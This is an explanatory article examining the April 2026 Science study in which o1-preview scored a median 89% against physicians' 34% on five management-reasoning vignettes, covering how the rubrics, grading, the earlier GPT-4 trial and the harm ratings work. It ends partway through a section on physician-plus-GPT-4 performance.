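# OpenAI's o1-preview and physicians on management reasoning: the 89% versus 34% result in the April 2026 Science study

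## The study, its headline figures and the terms needed to read them

On 30 April 2026 *Science* published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It compared physicians with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on reasoning about patients. In one of its six experiments, the researchers gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, five written patient cases and asked which tests a doctor should order next, which treatment to give and what to arrange afterwards. o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points. On the same cases GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median of 42% working alone. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median of 41%, and those with conventional resources, meaning whatever they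 normally look things up in except a language model, had a median of 34%.

The GPT-4 and physician figures come from an earlier randomized trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The *Science* team reused its cases, scoring sheets and scores, and added o1-preview's answers. The difference between 89% and 34% is 55 percentage points. These percentages measure points earned on a scoring sheet, so a median of 34% does not mean that physicians treated a third of patients correctly. Goh and colleagues warn that a score of 40% on these sheets is neither a pass nor a fail.

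### Management reasoning and diagnosis

Diagnostic reasoning is working out what a patient has, while management reasoning is deciding which tests, treatment, monitoring and follow-up the patient should get. The two overlap, since doctors often order tests to reach a diagnosis. In *Management Reasoning*, a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018) pointed out that most research on clinical reasoning had dealt with diagnosis. They described management as mainly a matter of setting priorities, making decisions with the patient and monitoring what happens, and as typically more complex than diagnosis.

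A year later, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) set out the contrast in more detail in *Management Reasoning*. In diagnosis, a doctor classifies a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results under a label that is usually right or wrong. The patient's wishes should not influence the diagnosis, and with enough information a doctor can settle it at a single moment. A management problem usually has several reasonable answers. Preferences, costs and what the local hospital can provide can all legitimately affect the choice, and the plan is expected to change as the patient responds. For example, a patient's fear of needles has no bearing on whether she has cancer, but it may well affect how her doctor tests for it. According to CLOSLER's *Management Reasoning*, an essay from a Johns Hopkins site on clinical practice, a doctor can also leave a diagnosis provisional but often cannot delay acting.

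Goh and colleagues illustrate this with a lung nodule 2 cm across, which doctors come upon by chance in the upper lobe of a hospital patient. A nodule of that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer. That much is medical knowledge, and it holds for every such patient. What to do about it differs:

- For a patient who is unlikely to come back, an immediate biopsy may be best.
- Where the health system can reliably organize follow-up, the doctor might schedule the biopsy for after discharge.
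- A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan, which shows how active the tissue is, as an outpatient.
- If the patient has a limited life expectancy, repeated imaging over time may be enough.

Each of these could be the right choice or a poor one, depending on the patient. Waiting is also a decision and carries risks.

How doctors get from such a problem to a plan is less settled. One influential idea is the "management script", a term Parsons, Wijesekera and Rencic proposed in 2020 for a clinician's stored knowledge of the possible actions for a given problem. In Academic Medicine's *The Management Script in Action*, Parsons and Wijesekera compare the script to a menu rather than a checklist that prescribes every step. In their example, a trainee presents the case of a 75-year-old man with acute kidney injury, probably from dehydration combined with a urinary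 obstruction. She proposes fluids, a catheter and a blood test. Her supervisor then prompts her with a template (laboratory tests, imaging, procedures, specialists, medications, monitoring), and she adds urine tests, an ultrasound, a drug for his enlarged prostate, daily weight checks, and a kidney specialist if he gets worse. She must then choose from the menu for this particular man, which Parsons and Wijesekera call the "hard" part.

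A respondent can be better at listing sensible options than at choosing among them, and how much a score reflects each skill depends on what the scoring sheet rewards. This matters for interpreting the 89%, because graders in the trial gave credit for answers that an expert panel had judged reasonable and deducted nothing for wrong ones.

Another research group, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, concluded in *Management Reasoning* (2023) that management reasoning happens between people and not only in the clinician's mind. They reviewed videos of simulated outpatient visits and identified 12 features of this reasoning, including negotiation with the patient, prognosis and time management. In their four-step model, the clinician calls up a script, identifies options and starts explaining them, decides with the patient, then monitors and adjusts. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten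 videos, each between 45 seconds and seven minutes long, which the same researchers also used for *Management reasoning scripts* (2022). In one video, a physician fluently explained the reason for treatment, recommended a drug, listed its side effects and arranged follow-up, all without letting the patient speak. The researchers counted this visit among the least effective they watched, though the same plan might have looked perfectly good on paper.

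If this account is right, a written case can test only part of management reasoning. It can state a patient's preferences and circumstances, and a good answer will use them. But nobody has to draw those facts out of the patient, and nobody sees her again two weeks later to find out whether the plan worked. This limit applied equally to the physicians in the trial and to the models.

### What o1-preview is

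OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 as the first of a series of models trained to spend longer on a problem before answering (OpenAI, 2024). *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) says that the company used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to improve the model's "chain of thought", the text it generates while working towards an answer. Users do not see this text in full. The model can use it to split a hard problem into steps, notice and correct mistakes, or drop an approach that is not working. OpenAI found that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computation when answering. GPT-4, an earlier model, had no such training. Users could ask it to reason step by step, but it did not routinely work through problems at length.

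o1-preview was an early version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, and the two models performed differently. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported that o1-preview got 44.6% of problems right on a single attempt and o1 got 74.4%. These scores don't show which model would write the better plan for a patient with a lung nodule, but the gap means that one model's results can't be assumed to hold for the other.

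Neither model is current. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, says the company shut off o1-preview in its API, the interface through which outside software and researchers use a model, on 28 July 2025, nine months before the *Science* article appeared. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the experiment on the same model through the API, but they can give the cases to newer models. Brodeur and colleagues expect those to do as well or better.

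### Reading the scores

Each of the five cases is a clinical vignette, a written patient case followed by questions. The *Science* article calls them the Grey Matters cases, after the podcast series the trial's researchers built them from. Graders marked the answers with a rubric, a sheet that lists which answers earn points and how many. The rubrics had different maximum scores, so the researchers converted each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

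The median is the middle score once all the scores are in order, so a few very good or very bad answers barely move it. The interquartile range, or IQR, is the range that holds the middle half of the scores. It ran from 79% to 91% for o1-preview, 23% to 48% for physicians with conventional resources, 33% to 52% for GPT-4 alone, and 31% to 54% for physicians with GPT-4. About three quarters of the scores for physicians with conventional resources were therefore at or below 48%, while about three quarters of o1-preview's were at or above 79%, so there would still be a gap if the scores were compared using another average, such as the mean. The spread in the physicians' scores reflects differences between people as well as in case difficulty, whereas the spread in o1-preview's scores comes from one model's repeated attempts at five cases.

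Kappa (κ) measures how far graders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is stricter than a simple percentage because two graders who each give nearly every answer full marks will agree most of the time even if they haven't read carefully, and kappa discounts that agreement. The two physicians who graded o1-preview's management answers reached a kappa of 0.71, which researchers conventionally describe as substantial. This shows that they applied the rubrics in much the same way, but kappa does not measure whether the rubrics capture good care.

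A historical control is a comparison group whose data researchers collected in an earlier study. The physicians and GPT-4 are historical controls for o1-preview. Such comparisons are common and save researchers from having to recruit another 92 physicians. However, anything else that changed between the two studies, such as who did the grading, can also affect the difference between the groups.

The 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported a median of 86% for o1-preview, with the same three medians for GPT-4 and the physicians as in *Science*. The 89% in *Science* supersedes the 86% figure, and the word "superhuman" is not in the published title.

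### Six experiments, two models and several groups of physicians

The management experiment is one part of a larger study. In the table, "attending physicians" are fully trained doctors who practise independently, "residents" are doctors still training in a specialty, and NEJM is the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Experiment | Task | Model | Cases | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
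| NEJM clinicopathological conferences | List possible diagnoses for difficult published cases; choose the next test | o1-preview | 143 for diagnosis, 136 for the next test | GPT-4 on 70 of the cases; physicians on 101 |
| NEJM Healer | Write up the reasoning behind a diagnosis | o1-preview | 20, each in four stages | GPT-4, attending physicians, residents |
| Grey Matters | Decide on tests, treatment and next steps | o1-preview | 5 | GPT-4 alone; 46 physicians with GPT-4; 46 with conventional resources |
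| Landmark diagnostic cases | Diagnose, give evidence for and against, suggest next steps | o1-preview | 6 | GPT-4 alone; 25 physicians with GPT-4; 25 with conventional resources |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimate the chance of disease before and after a test | o1-preview | 5 | GPT-4; 553 practitioners |
| Emergency room | Give a second opinion on the diagnosis from real records | o1 | 76 patients, at three points in their care | GPT-4o, another OpenAI model; 2 attending physicians |

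The 89% management result comes from o1-preview's answers on five vignettes. The full o1 model appears only in the emergency room experiment, where the researchers asked for diagnoses. No experiment in the study had a model write treatment plans for the emergency patients. The two models are easy to confuse because the article's abstract refers throughout to a single "LLM" and the journal's editorial summary refers to "the OpenAI o1 series". News coverage combined the two results in a similar way. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, an NPR report from the day of publication, describes one AI model that excels at both diagnosing patients and managing their care, with the real emergency patients as the lead example.

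The abstract refers to "hundreds of physicians", and Arjun Manrai, one of the senior authors, told NPR that the model "outperformed our very large physician baseline". The abstract's phrase is accurate for the paper as a whole, but most of those physicians come from the probability experiment, which has no connection with the 34%. The comparison data for that experiment come from a survey conducted in 2018 and 2019 and reported by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. The survey's 553 respondents were 290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so 492 were physicians. A typical question described a 45-year-old woman with no particular risk factors and asked how likely she was to have breast cancer, first before a mammogram and then after a positive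 or negative result. The survey also asked whether respondents would treat in some of these situations, but the *Science* comparison used the probability estimates.

The other groups are much smaller. The NEJM Healer comparison used 21 attending physicians and 18 residents from an earlier study (HealthDay, 2024), and the landmark diagnostic cases used 50 physicians. The 34% comes from 46 physicians, the half of the 2023–2024 trial that worked without a language model. They completed 197 cases in total, so the boxplot in *Science* shows close to 200 scores for this group, but most of the physicians contributed several.

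## How the five management cases and their scoring rubrics were made

### From a podcast to five vignettes

Goh and colleagues adapted the five cases for their trial from "Gray Matters", a teaching series for practising doctors on the internal medicine podcast *Core IM*. Listeners can earn continuing-education credit through the American College of Physicians. Generalists and subspecialists worked on each case together. They included Adam Rodman, a senior author of both the trial and the *Science* study, and Andrew Parsons, who had co-written the work on management scripts. They looked for decisions with no clear right answer and chose a range of topics from general medicine. The trial used five cases because nobody in the early pilots finished more than five in an hour, the length of a trial session.

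The team based the vignettes on real patients and removed identifying details, but nobody scored the answers against what later happened to those patients.

The team specially adapted the cases, so neither the physicians nor GPT-4 had access to them beforehand, but the underlying problems were public. Core IM's *#117 Atrial Fibrillation*, a Gray Matters episode from 18 January 2023, covers when to start blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat that appears after surgery, what its duration implies about the risk of clots, and which devices can monitor the heart after discharge. One of the trial's cases poses much the same questions, so the episode is probably its source, although Goh and colleagues do not name it.

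The podcast's makers put a transcript online, so o1-preview may have learned from a discussion of this problem during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Brodeur and colleagues report that this stage ended in October 2023. Any physician in the trial who followed the podcast may also have learned from the discussion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues first released the scoring sheet with their preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in August 2024, after o1-preview's pretraining had ended. Newer models could have been trained on the sheet, and anyone who repeats the test on them has to account for that.

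Physicians received each case in sections. They had to answer the questions on one section before seeing the next, and they could not change their answers afterward. In the heart-rhythm case, for example, they answered questions about the day after surgery without knowing that the problem would return three days later. These rules prevented participants from revising early answers in hindsight, and doctors on a ward also have to make decisions without knowing what will happen next.

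The models seem to have received the whole case at once, so they could have used later events to answer the opening question. The GPT-4 prompt that the trial's team published contains both halves of the heart-rhythm case and all its questions in a single text, and Brodeur and colleagues used the same prompt for o1-preview. Seeing the second half probably helped little on this case, because nothing in it suggests the tests that earn points in the first half.

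### How the panels agreed on the answers

Graders of a management case have no biopsy or other final result to check an answer against, and Goh and colleagues call the range of reasonable answers the "paramount challenge" in assessing management reasoning. For each case, Goh and colleagues convened a five-person panel of one study team member, two generalists and two subspecialists in the relevant field. The five panels account for the 25 physician experts Brodeur and colleagues mention.

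The panels used a modified Delphi process. The Delphi method gets a joint judgement from experts without letting the most senior or talkative person decide. In its classic form, each expert answers a questionnaire alone, a coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of the replies, and the experts revise their answers after reading it. The rounds continue until opinions settle. Modified versions differ from this in many ways, such as starting from a draft list or letting the experts talk to each other.

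Goh and colleagues say that their process was iterative, but they do not report how many rounds it took, whether the experts replied anonymously or how much agreement an item needed. Readers therefore can't tell how much the experts disagreed about any rubric item. A rubric might look the same whether all five panellists supported a treatment or two would have withheld it.

The team then tested the rubrics on two pilot groups, ten people in total, and refined them based on users' feedback. Three graders scored the pilot answers independently and met to settle their differences. A pilot like this can reveal unclear wording or a line that two graders read differently, but not whether people with high scores look after patients better.

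Two members of the team also labelled every question as a diagnostic decision, a management decision or factual recall (for example, which risk factors make a lung nodule more likely to be cancer), and agreed on all the labels. Every case contained management questions. Of the 375 cases that physicians completed, 147 included factual questions and 149 included diagnostic questions, which would be consistent with each type appearing in two of the five vignettes. The total score therefore includes some recall and diagnosis, but is mostly based on management.

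### The scoring rules

Each rubric awards points for reasonable answers, up to a maximum for each question and sometimes a separate limit for a group of similar answers. For instance, a physician might earn one point each for any two items on a list of four and nothing for naming the others. Graders don't deduct points for superfluous or wrong answers.

After conversion to a 0-to-100 scale, one point on a 23-point rubric is worth 4.3 percentage points. A point on a longer rubric is worth less, so a case does not count for more just because its panel wrote a longer list.

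Mistakes can still lower a score under these rules. Someone who picks the wrong treatment when a question calls for a single choice misses the points for the right one, but a wrong item in a list loses no points as long as the right ones are there too.

### A 23-point example: atrial fibrillation after surgery

The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* contains one complete case with its rubric and two physicians' answers. In the case, a 72-year-old woman with diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure has an urgent open operation to remove a perforated gallbladder. The next day, her heart monitor detects three episodes of atrial fibrillation, each lasting 15 to 20 seconds. This disordered rhythm in the heart's upper chambers allows clots to form, which can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. She has no symptoms and is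 otherwise recovering well. Question 1 is whether she needs any further monitoring, tests or treatment.

The case then moves to the fourth day after surgery, the day before she is due to go home. She has another episode, again without symptoms, which lasts two hours and stops by itself. Question 2 is whether to start therapeutic anticoagulation, meaning a full dose of a blood thinner, and what would influence the decision. The decision is hard because treatment would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of bleeding only days after an open operation, and the arrhythmia may be a passing reaction to surgery and infection. Question 3 is which drug would be best if she did start. Question 4 is whether to send her home with a portable heart monitor, which type, what to consider in choosing one and how to use the results.

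The two sample answers scored 21 and 8 out of 23. Goh and colleagues published only these totals, so the marks for individual lines in the table were reconstructed by matching each answer to the rubric.

| Rubric line | Points available | Higher-scoring answer | Lower-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1:** low-dose blood thinner to prevent clots in the veins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thyroid test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
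| Up to two of: echocardiogram (heart ultrasound), blood salts, other triggers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Question 2:** yes, start full anticoagulation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Patient's preference or tolerance of risk | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stroke-risk score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Up to three of: bleeding-risk score, length of episodes, number of episodes, echocardiogram findings, share of time in atrial fibrillation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
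| **Question 3:** apixaban or another accepted drug | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Question 4:** yes, send home with a monitor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holter or patch monitor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to two of: cost, insurance approval, length of monitoring, risk of a lethal rhythm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Use the results to decide on anticoagulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to two of: use them to decide on rate control, rhythm control, more tests | 2 | 2 | 1 |
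| **Sum of the lines** | **23** | **20** | **8** |
| **Published total** | **23** | **21** | **8** |

The reconstructed score for the higher-scoring answer is one point too low, so the graders must have read some line more generously. They may have accepted the physician's mention of apixaban under Question 1 as the preventive blood thinner, or counted another factor under Question 2. They probably also carried over the stroke-risk score, which the physician named only under Question 1. The reconstructed score for the lower-scoring answer is 8, although the points could be divided differently and give the same total. If the graders gave that physician a point for mentioning the length of the episodes when explaining the decision, they withheld one elsewhere.

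The two answers scored 91% and 35%, close to the medians of 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The medians pool all five cases, so neither answer is typical of its group, but the two give some idea of what answers with such scores can look like.

Both physicians wanted an echocardiogram, named apixaban, and would have sent the woman home with a patch monitor and used its readings to decide about anticoagulation. They differed over whether to start treatment before she left. The higher-scoring physician said yes, with the option of stopping later. The lower-scoring physician said not yet, because of the recent surgery and the length of the episodes, and asked for an early cardiology appointment. The rubric gives 2 points for "yes" and none for "no", even though the team had looked for problems with no clear right answer.

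That decision accounts for only 2 of the 15 points the lower-scoring physician missed. On the reconstruction above, another 3 were for care the answer left out: the preventive blood thinner, the thyroid test and one more check, such as blood salts. The other 10 were for considerations the physician did not write down, including the patient's preferences, her stroke and bleeding risks, the cost of the monitor and further uses for its readings. Adding those considerations without changing any orders would have raised the score to 18 out of 23, or 78%.

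Giving points for considerations is reasonable, because a doctor who never asks what a patient wants is managing that patient badly, and graders can only credit what they can read. But a low score can come from a poor plan or from a decent plan with little explanation, and readers cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

The example also shows that an answer can include questionable advice or an unsupported detail without losing points. The higher-scoring physician raised the idea of starting apixaban in reply to Question 1, when the woman was one day out of open surgery and had spent at most a minute in atrial fibrillation. The panel listed only a preventive dose for that stage. If it considered full treatment premature, the graders could not deduct points for it. GPT-4's published answer to the same case justifies its choice of drug by citing the patient's stage II kidney disease,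 which the vignette doesn't mention. Apixaban still qualifies for all 3 points, and it is one of the two drugs GPT-4 named. GPT-4 gained nothing from hedging, however, because it called a definitive recommendation on anticoagulation "challenging", and only an answer that says yes can earn the 2 points for the decision.

Graders agreed more closely on this case than on any of the other four, with a kappa of 0.90. The lowest kappa was 0.58, so the published example is probably the clearest of the five rubrics.

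### A longer list: unexplained weight loss

Allen Li, writing as allenlimd, describes another rubric, from the supplement to the *Science* article, in a critique of the study titled *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. According to Li, its first question is about investigating involuntary weight loss and offers 19 points across 22 listed items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns 1 point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford enough to eat. The rubric deducts no points for ordering unnecessary or wrong tests. Brodeur and colleagues deposited the rubrics in Zenodo, a public repository, but researchers have to ask Rodman for the full cases.

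Full marks on this question require far more items than on the opening question of the heart-rhythm case, where four well-chosen items are enough. If most items on the weight-loss list are worth a point, as the two that Li names are, a physician who listed six sensible first steps would earn 6 of 19, or 32%. Those six steps might be a good start in a clinic, because doctors often order a few tests and see the results before deciding whether to go on. A physician who interpreted the question as "what would you do first?" would score much lower than one who took it to mean "what might you do at some stage?"

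Giving the CT scan and the food question equal points has some justification, because lack of food can cause weight loss, asking about it takes little effort, and doctors easily forget to. But a physician who forgets to ask about food loses as many points as one who misses the scan, even though missing the scan could be more serious for a patient with a hidden tumour.

Li also reports an exception to the pattern. An antibiotics question in the same rubric explicitly lists some clinically wrong choices as worth zero points, so graders know not to give credit for them. A physician who chooses one misses the points for a correct choice but has none deducted, and so gets the same score on that line as someone who leaves it blank.

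### What a score of 34% means

Goh and colleagues tried to make each rubric as thorough as possible for its case, so a higher score reflects a more comprehensive answer. They set no threshold for good care, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

On the heart-rhythm rubric, the physicians' median of 34% would be about 8 points. Physicians may have lost many of the other points for things they left unsaid. There is no pass mark, but that does not make 34% acceptable, because some of the missing points are for care that the panel thought reasonable and the physician did not propose.

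Scores without a pass mark can still support a comparison between people who answered the same questions. The gap of 55 percentage points between o1-preview and the physicians would be between 12 and 13 points on the heart-rhythm rubric, roughly the distance between the two sample answers. A score for acknowledged experts would help in judging the size of the gap, but Goh and colleagues do not report how the panellists, or other specialists who had not seen the rubrics, would have done with the same five cases and the same hour. If such experts scored 80%, the physicians' 34% would look like a serious shortfall, whereas if they scored 45%, the rubrics would mostly be measuring how much of a long list people write down under time pressure.

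### Why there are no penalties, and what remains untested

Goh and colleagues defend the lack of deductions by saying that established examinations also don't deduct points, naming Step 2 Clinical Skills, formerly part of the US medical licensing examination, and the UK's Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills. They wanted scores that were easy to interpret and rewarded appropriate decisions instead of punishing errors. They acknowledge that the method does not capture the harm a wrong decision could do. A reviewer rated possible harm separately, and those ratings did not affect the score.

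The precedent is a fair but limited defence of the marking method. Both examinations use a pass standard to judge whether a candidate is competent, but the Grey Matters rubrics have none. Examiners also designed those tests for human candidates, who have limited time and seldom write down everything they can think of.

In the preprint, Goh and colleagues conceded that physicians using GPT-4 might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". In the published article, they instead adjusted for length and argued that the maximum score for each question rewards appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. The heart-rhythm rubric partly supports this argument, since naming five factors under Question 2 earns no more than naming three, but a maximum as high as 19 points does much less to discourage long lists.

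The published article also says that nobody had gathered evidence of the rubrics' validity outside the trial. A rubric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and agreement between graders cannot show that. To test this, researchers could ask independent specialists to rank the same plans without seeing the rubric, then check whether the rankings match the scores. They could also check whether experienced physicians outscore trainees, or whether high scorers make better decisions with real patients.

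Brodeur and colleagues reused the rubrics for o1-preview without reporting any such test. In their preprint's abstract, they nevertheless described the study's vignette experiments as assessed "with validated psychometrics". The phrase fits the scale used for the NEJM Healer cases, which other researchers had validated earlier, but it is a stronger claim than the trial's investigators made for the Grey Matters rubrics. It does not appear in the *Science* abstract.

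## The 2023–2024 trial that produced the physician and GPT-4 scores

### Who took part

Goh and colleagues gave the five cases to 92 physicians between 30 November 2023 and 21 April 2024. They recruited through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia, and offered residents $100 and attending physicians $200 to complete a one-hour session. Participants had to be licensed, practising, and at least two years past medical school, with training in internal, family or emergency medicine, according to *Physician Reasoning on Management Cases With Large Language Models*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration.

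Of the 92 physicians, 67 (73%) were attendings and 25 (27%) were residents. Sixty-eight (74%) worked in internal medicine, 18 in emergency medicine and 6 in family medicine. Their median experience was 5.8 years, which Goh and colleagues describe as time in practice in one place and as years in medical training in another. Twenty-two (24%) used GPT models at least weekly, while 19 had never used one or had used one only once.

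The team randomly assigned 46 physicians to work with GPT-4 and 46 to work without it. The two groups had nearly the same number of attending physicians (34 and 33) and the same number of weekly GPT users (11 each). They differed most in specialty, with 36 internal medicine physicians in the GPT-4 group and 32 in the other. Because assignment was random, any clear difference between the groups' scores probably comes from access to GPT-4 rather than from differences between the physicians.

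### One hour and up to five cases

Participants worked in small groups, remotely or in a computer laboratory, with a study coordinator supervising. They typed their answers into an online survey. They were instructed to finish as many of the five cases as they could, but to prioritize quality over finishing.

Both groups could consult whatever they normally use at work, such as UpToDate (a clinical reference service), Epocrates (a medical reference app) or an internet search. The team told the control group not to use any language model, naming ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard and Gemini as examples. The other group also had GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. These physicians received basic instruction and could ask the coordinator for technical help, but Goh and colleagues deliberately gave them little training in writing prompts, because hospitals introducing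 such tools also offered their staff little training. The 41% median therefore reflects how physicians used GPT-4 after a short introduction, and practised users might have scored higher.

Most participants did not finish all five cases. The control group completed 197 of 230 possible cases, and the GPT-4 group completed 178. The main analysis included only completed cases, so unfinished ones did not count as zeros. Running out of time could still lower a score if a physician rushed the last few answers. Physicians in the control group averaged 11.5 minutes per case, and those with GPT-4 averaged a little over 13.

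### GPT-4 without a physician

To get the GPT-4-alone results, the researchers wrote one prompt and pasted each case and all its questions into it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* includes the prompt in its supplement. The prompt was "zero-shot," meaning that it contained no examples of good answers. In it, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was an experienced internal medicine physician taking a test of management skills and that the patients were not real. They also told it to answer yes-or-no questions directly. GPT-4 did not always do so, as in its noncommittal reply about the blood thinner in the heart-rhythm case.

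A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Goh and colleagues ran each case five times and had all 25 answers graded. Five runs show how much GPT-4's answers vary, but they are not equivalent to answers from five physicians with different training and habits. The team therefore treated all 25 answers as coming from a single participant in their statistics. They developed the prompt by testing and revising earlier versions but did not report how much the revisions changed the scores, so "GPT-4 alone" is best understood as GPT-4 with this particular prompt.

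### Grading

Adam Rodman, Eric Strong and Kathleen Lane, all members of the research team, did the grading. Two of them independently scored each completed case without knowing which group it came from. GPT-4's 25 answers were mixed in with the physicians', and the graders finished before anyone revealed the groups or analysed the data. When two graders' totals differed by more than 10% of the final score, they met to seek a consensus on the case.

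The graders agreed on 328 of the 400 cases (82%), with an overall kappa of 0.80, which is good agreement for free-text answers. However, Rodman and Strong had also helped write the cases, so the high kappa partly reflects a shared idea of which answers should earn points under the rubrics.

The graders were not told which group an answer came from, but they might well have guessed from its style whether a machine wrote it. GPT-4's published answer uses full, evenly phrased sentences, whereas the lower-scoring physician's reply to the opening question begins "TTE and trop/CKMB", shorthand for a heart ultrasound and blood tests for heart damage. Goh and colleagues do not report checking how often the graders could tell, and a correct guess could have made them stricter or more generous.

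### The scores

| Group | Completed cases | Mean score | Median score | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 197 | 35.7% | 34.4% | 22.5% to 47.8% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 178 | 43.0% | 41.3% | 30.6% to 54.1% |
| GPT-4 alone | 25 | 43.7% | 42% | 33% to 52% |

The trial's main results are means, while Brodeur and colleagues report medians in *Science*, so the same group of physicians can appear with a score of 36% in one account and 34% in another. A few high scores pull the means slightly above the medians.

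The two physician groups' means differ by 7.3 percentage points. Goh and colleagues' main estimate is 6.5 points because it comes from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for similarities among one physician's answers and for some cases being harder than others. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.7 to 10.2 points. GPT-4 very probably helped, but the gain was small. It equals about one and a half points on the 23-point heart-rhythm rubric, and longer answers account for part of it.

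The trial provides much weaker evidence about GPT-4 alone. GPT-4's scores were 7.3 points above the control group's after adjustment, but the interval runs from 0.7 points below to 15.4 points above. This estimate is larger than the one for physicians with GPT-4 but less certain, because the analysis counted all 25 of its answers as one participant. In Stanford's report on the trial, *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot*, Armitage (2025) wrote that the chatbot alone "outperformed" doctors without one. Its average was higher, but by the trial's statistical standard the difference could be due to chance.

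The number of completed cases in each group varies slightly within the article by Goh and colleagues. They count 176 cases from physicians with GPT-4 and 199 from the control group in the text, but 178 and 197 in the results table and figures. Both pairs add up to 375. Their 2024 preprint had the same mismatch. Brodeur and colleagues used 176 and 199 in the preprint of the *Science* study, then changed to 178 and 197 for publication. Nobody has explained the difference, though two cases may have been counted under the wrong group. Moving two cases out of nearly 200 would hardly change a median, and other researchers can check this with the trial's raw scores, which are in the public repository Figshare.

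### Results by type of question

The team also scored each type of question separately. The table shows mean scores for the two physician groups, with the adjusted differences and their 95% confidence intervals in percentage points. "Case-specific" questions depend on the details of the patient, and "general" ones do not. Each question has one of these two labels and one of the other three.

| Type of question | Conventional resources | With GPT-4 | Adjusted difference |
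|---|---|---|---|
| Management decisions | 33.4% | 40.5% | 6.1 (2.5 to 9.7) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 45.8% | 56.8% | 12.1 (3.1 to 21.0) |
| Factual recall | 53.8% | 62.9% | 9.6 (−3.1 to 22.3) |
| Case-specific | 34.9% | 42.4% | 6.2 (2.4 to 9.9) |
| General | 26.5% | 29.4% | 3.3 (−1.3 to 7.9) |

The control group's median on management questions alone was 30.0%, so the 34% total in *Science* slightly overstates the physicians' performance on management.

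The difference is largest for diagnostic questions, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 helps more with diagnosis than with management. Only about 40% of the completed cases included a diagnostic question, so the interval for diagnosis is wide, and it covers nearly all of the interval for management.

Physicians in the control group earned little more than half the points on the factual questions, even though they could look up the answers in UpToDate and Google. Gaps in knowledge are therefore unlikely to fully explain the low scores. Shortage of time, limited effort or uncertainty about how much detail the graders wanted could also have contributed, and the same pressures applied to the management questions.

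### The harm ratings

Answers lost no points for bad advice under the rubrics, so the team added a separate, exploratory rating of harm, which does not appear in the 2024 preprint. Rodman did all the ratings alone, without knowing which group an answer came from. He rated how likely each answer was to cause harm (low, medium or high) and how serious the harm could be (none, mild to moderate, or severe, including death). His ratings are for answers to individual questions, whereas the main scores are for whole cases.

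| Share of responses rated as | Conventional resources | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium likelihood of harm | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| High likelihood of harm | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Mild to moderate harm | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Severe harm or death | 7.5% | 7.7% |

These figures do not consistently favour either group. The physicians with GPT-4 gave fewer answers with a medium likelihood of harm but more with a high likelihood, and the shares for severe harm were almost the same in both groups. Goh and colleagues conclude that there was "little to no difference". In *Better Together*, the Beth Israel Deaconess press release, Mitchell (2025) made a stronger claim, announcing in the subheading that physicians with chatbots "made safer decisions". Mitchell cited mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of their responses, against 5.3% in the control group. The published article gives 4.0% instead of 3.7%. Even at 3.7%,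 a small difference in the mildest category of harm is weak support for the claim, especially since Mitchell also reports that severe harm was nearly identical.

Because there was only one rater, it is unknown whether another physician would have judged the same answers dangerous. This is a bigger problem for the harm ratings than for the main scores, because the harm ratings were not based on an itemized rubric. Goh and colleagues also published no harm figures for GPT-4 alone, so the trial cannot show whether GPT-4's answers were more or less dangerous than the physicians'.

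Rodman rated about one in thirteen responses in each physician group as potentially leading to severe harm or death, a risk the rubric scores do not measure.

### Why physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone

The trial did not show that physicians with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone. The physicians scored an adjusted 0.9 points lower, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 higher, so a modest benefit or cost from adding the physician remains possible. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and one of the trial's senior authors, told Armitage that he had said for years that a human and a computer together would do better than either alone.

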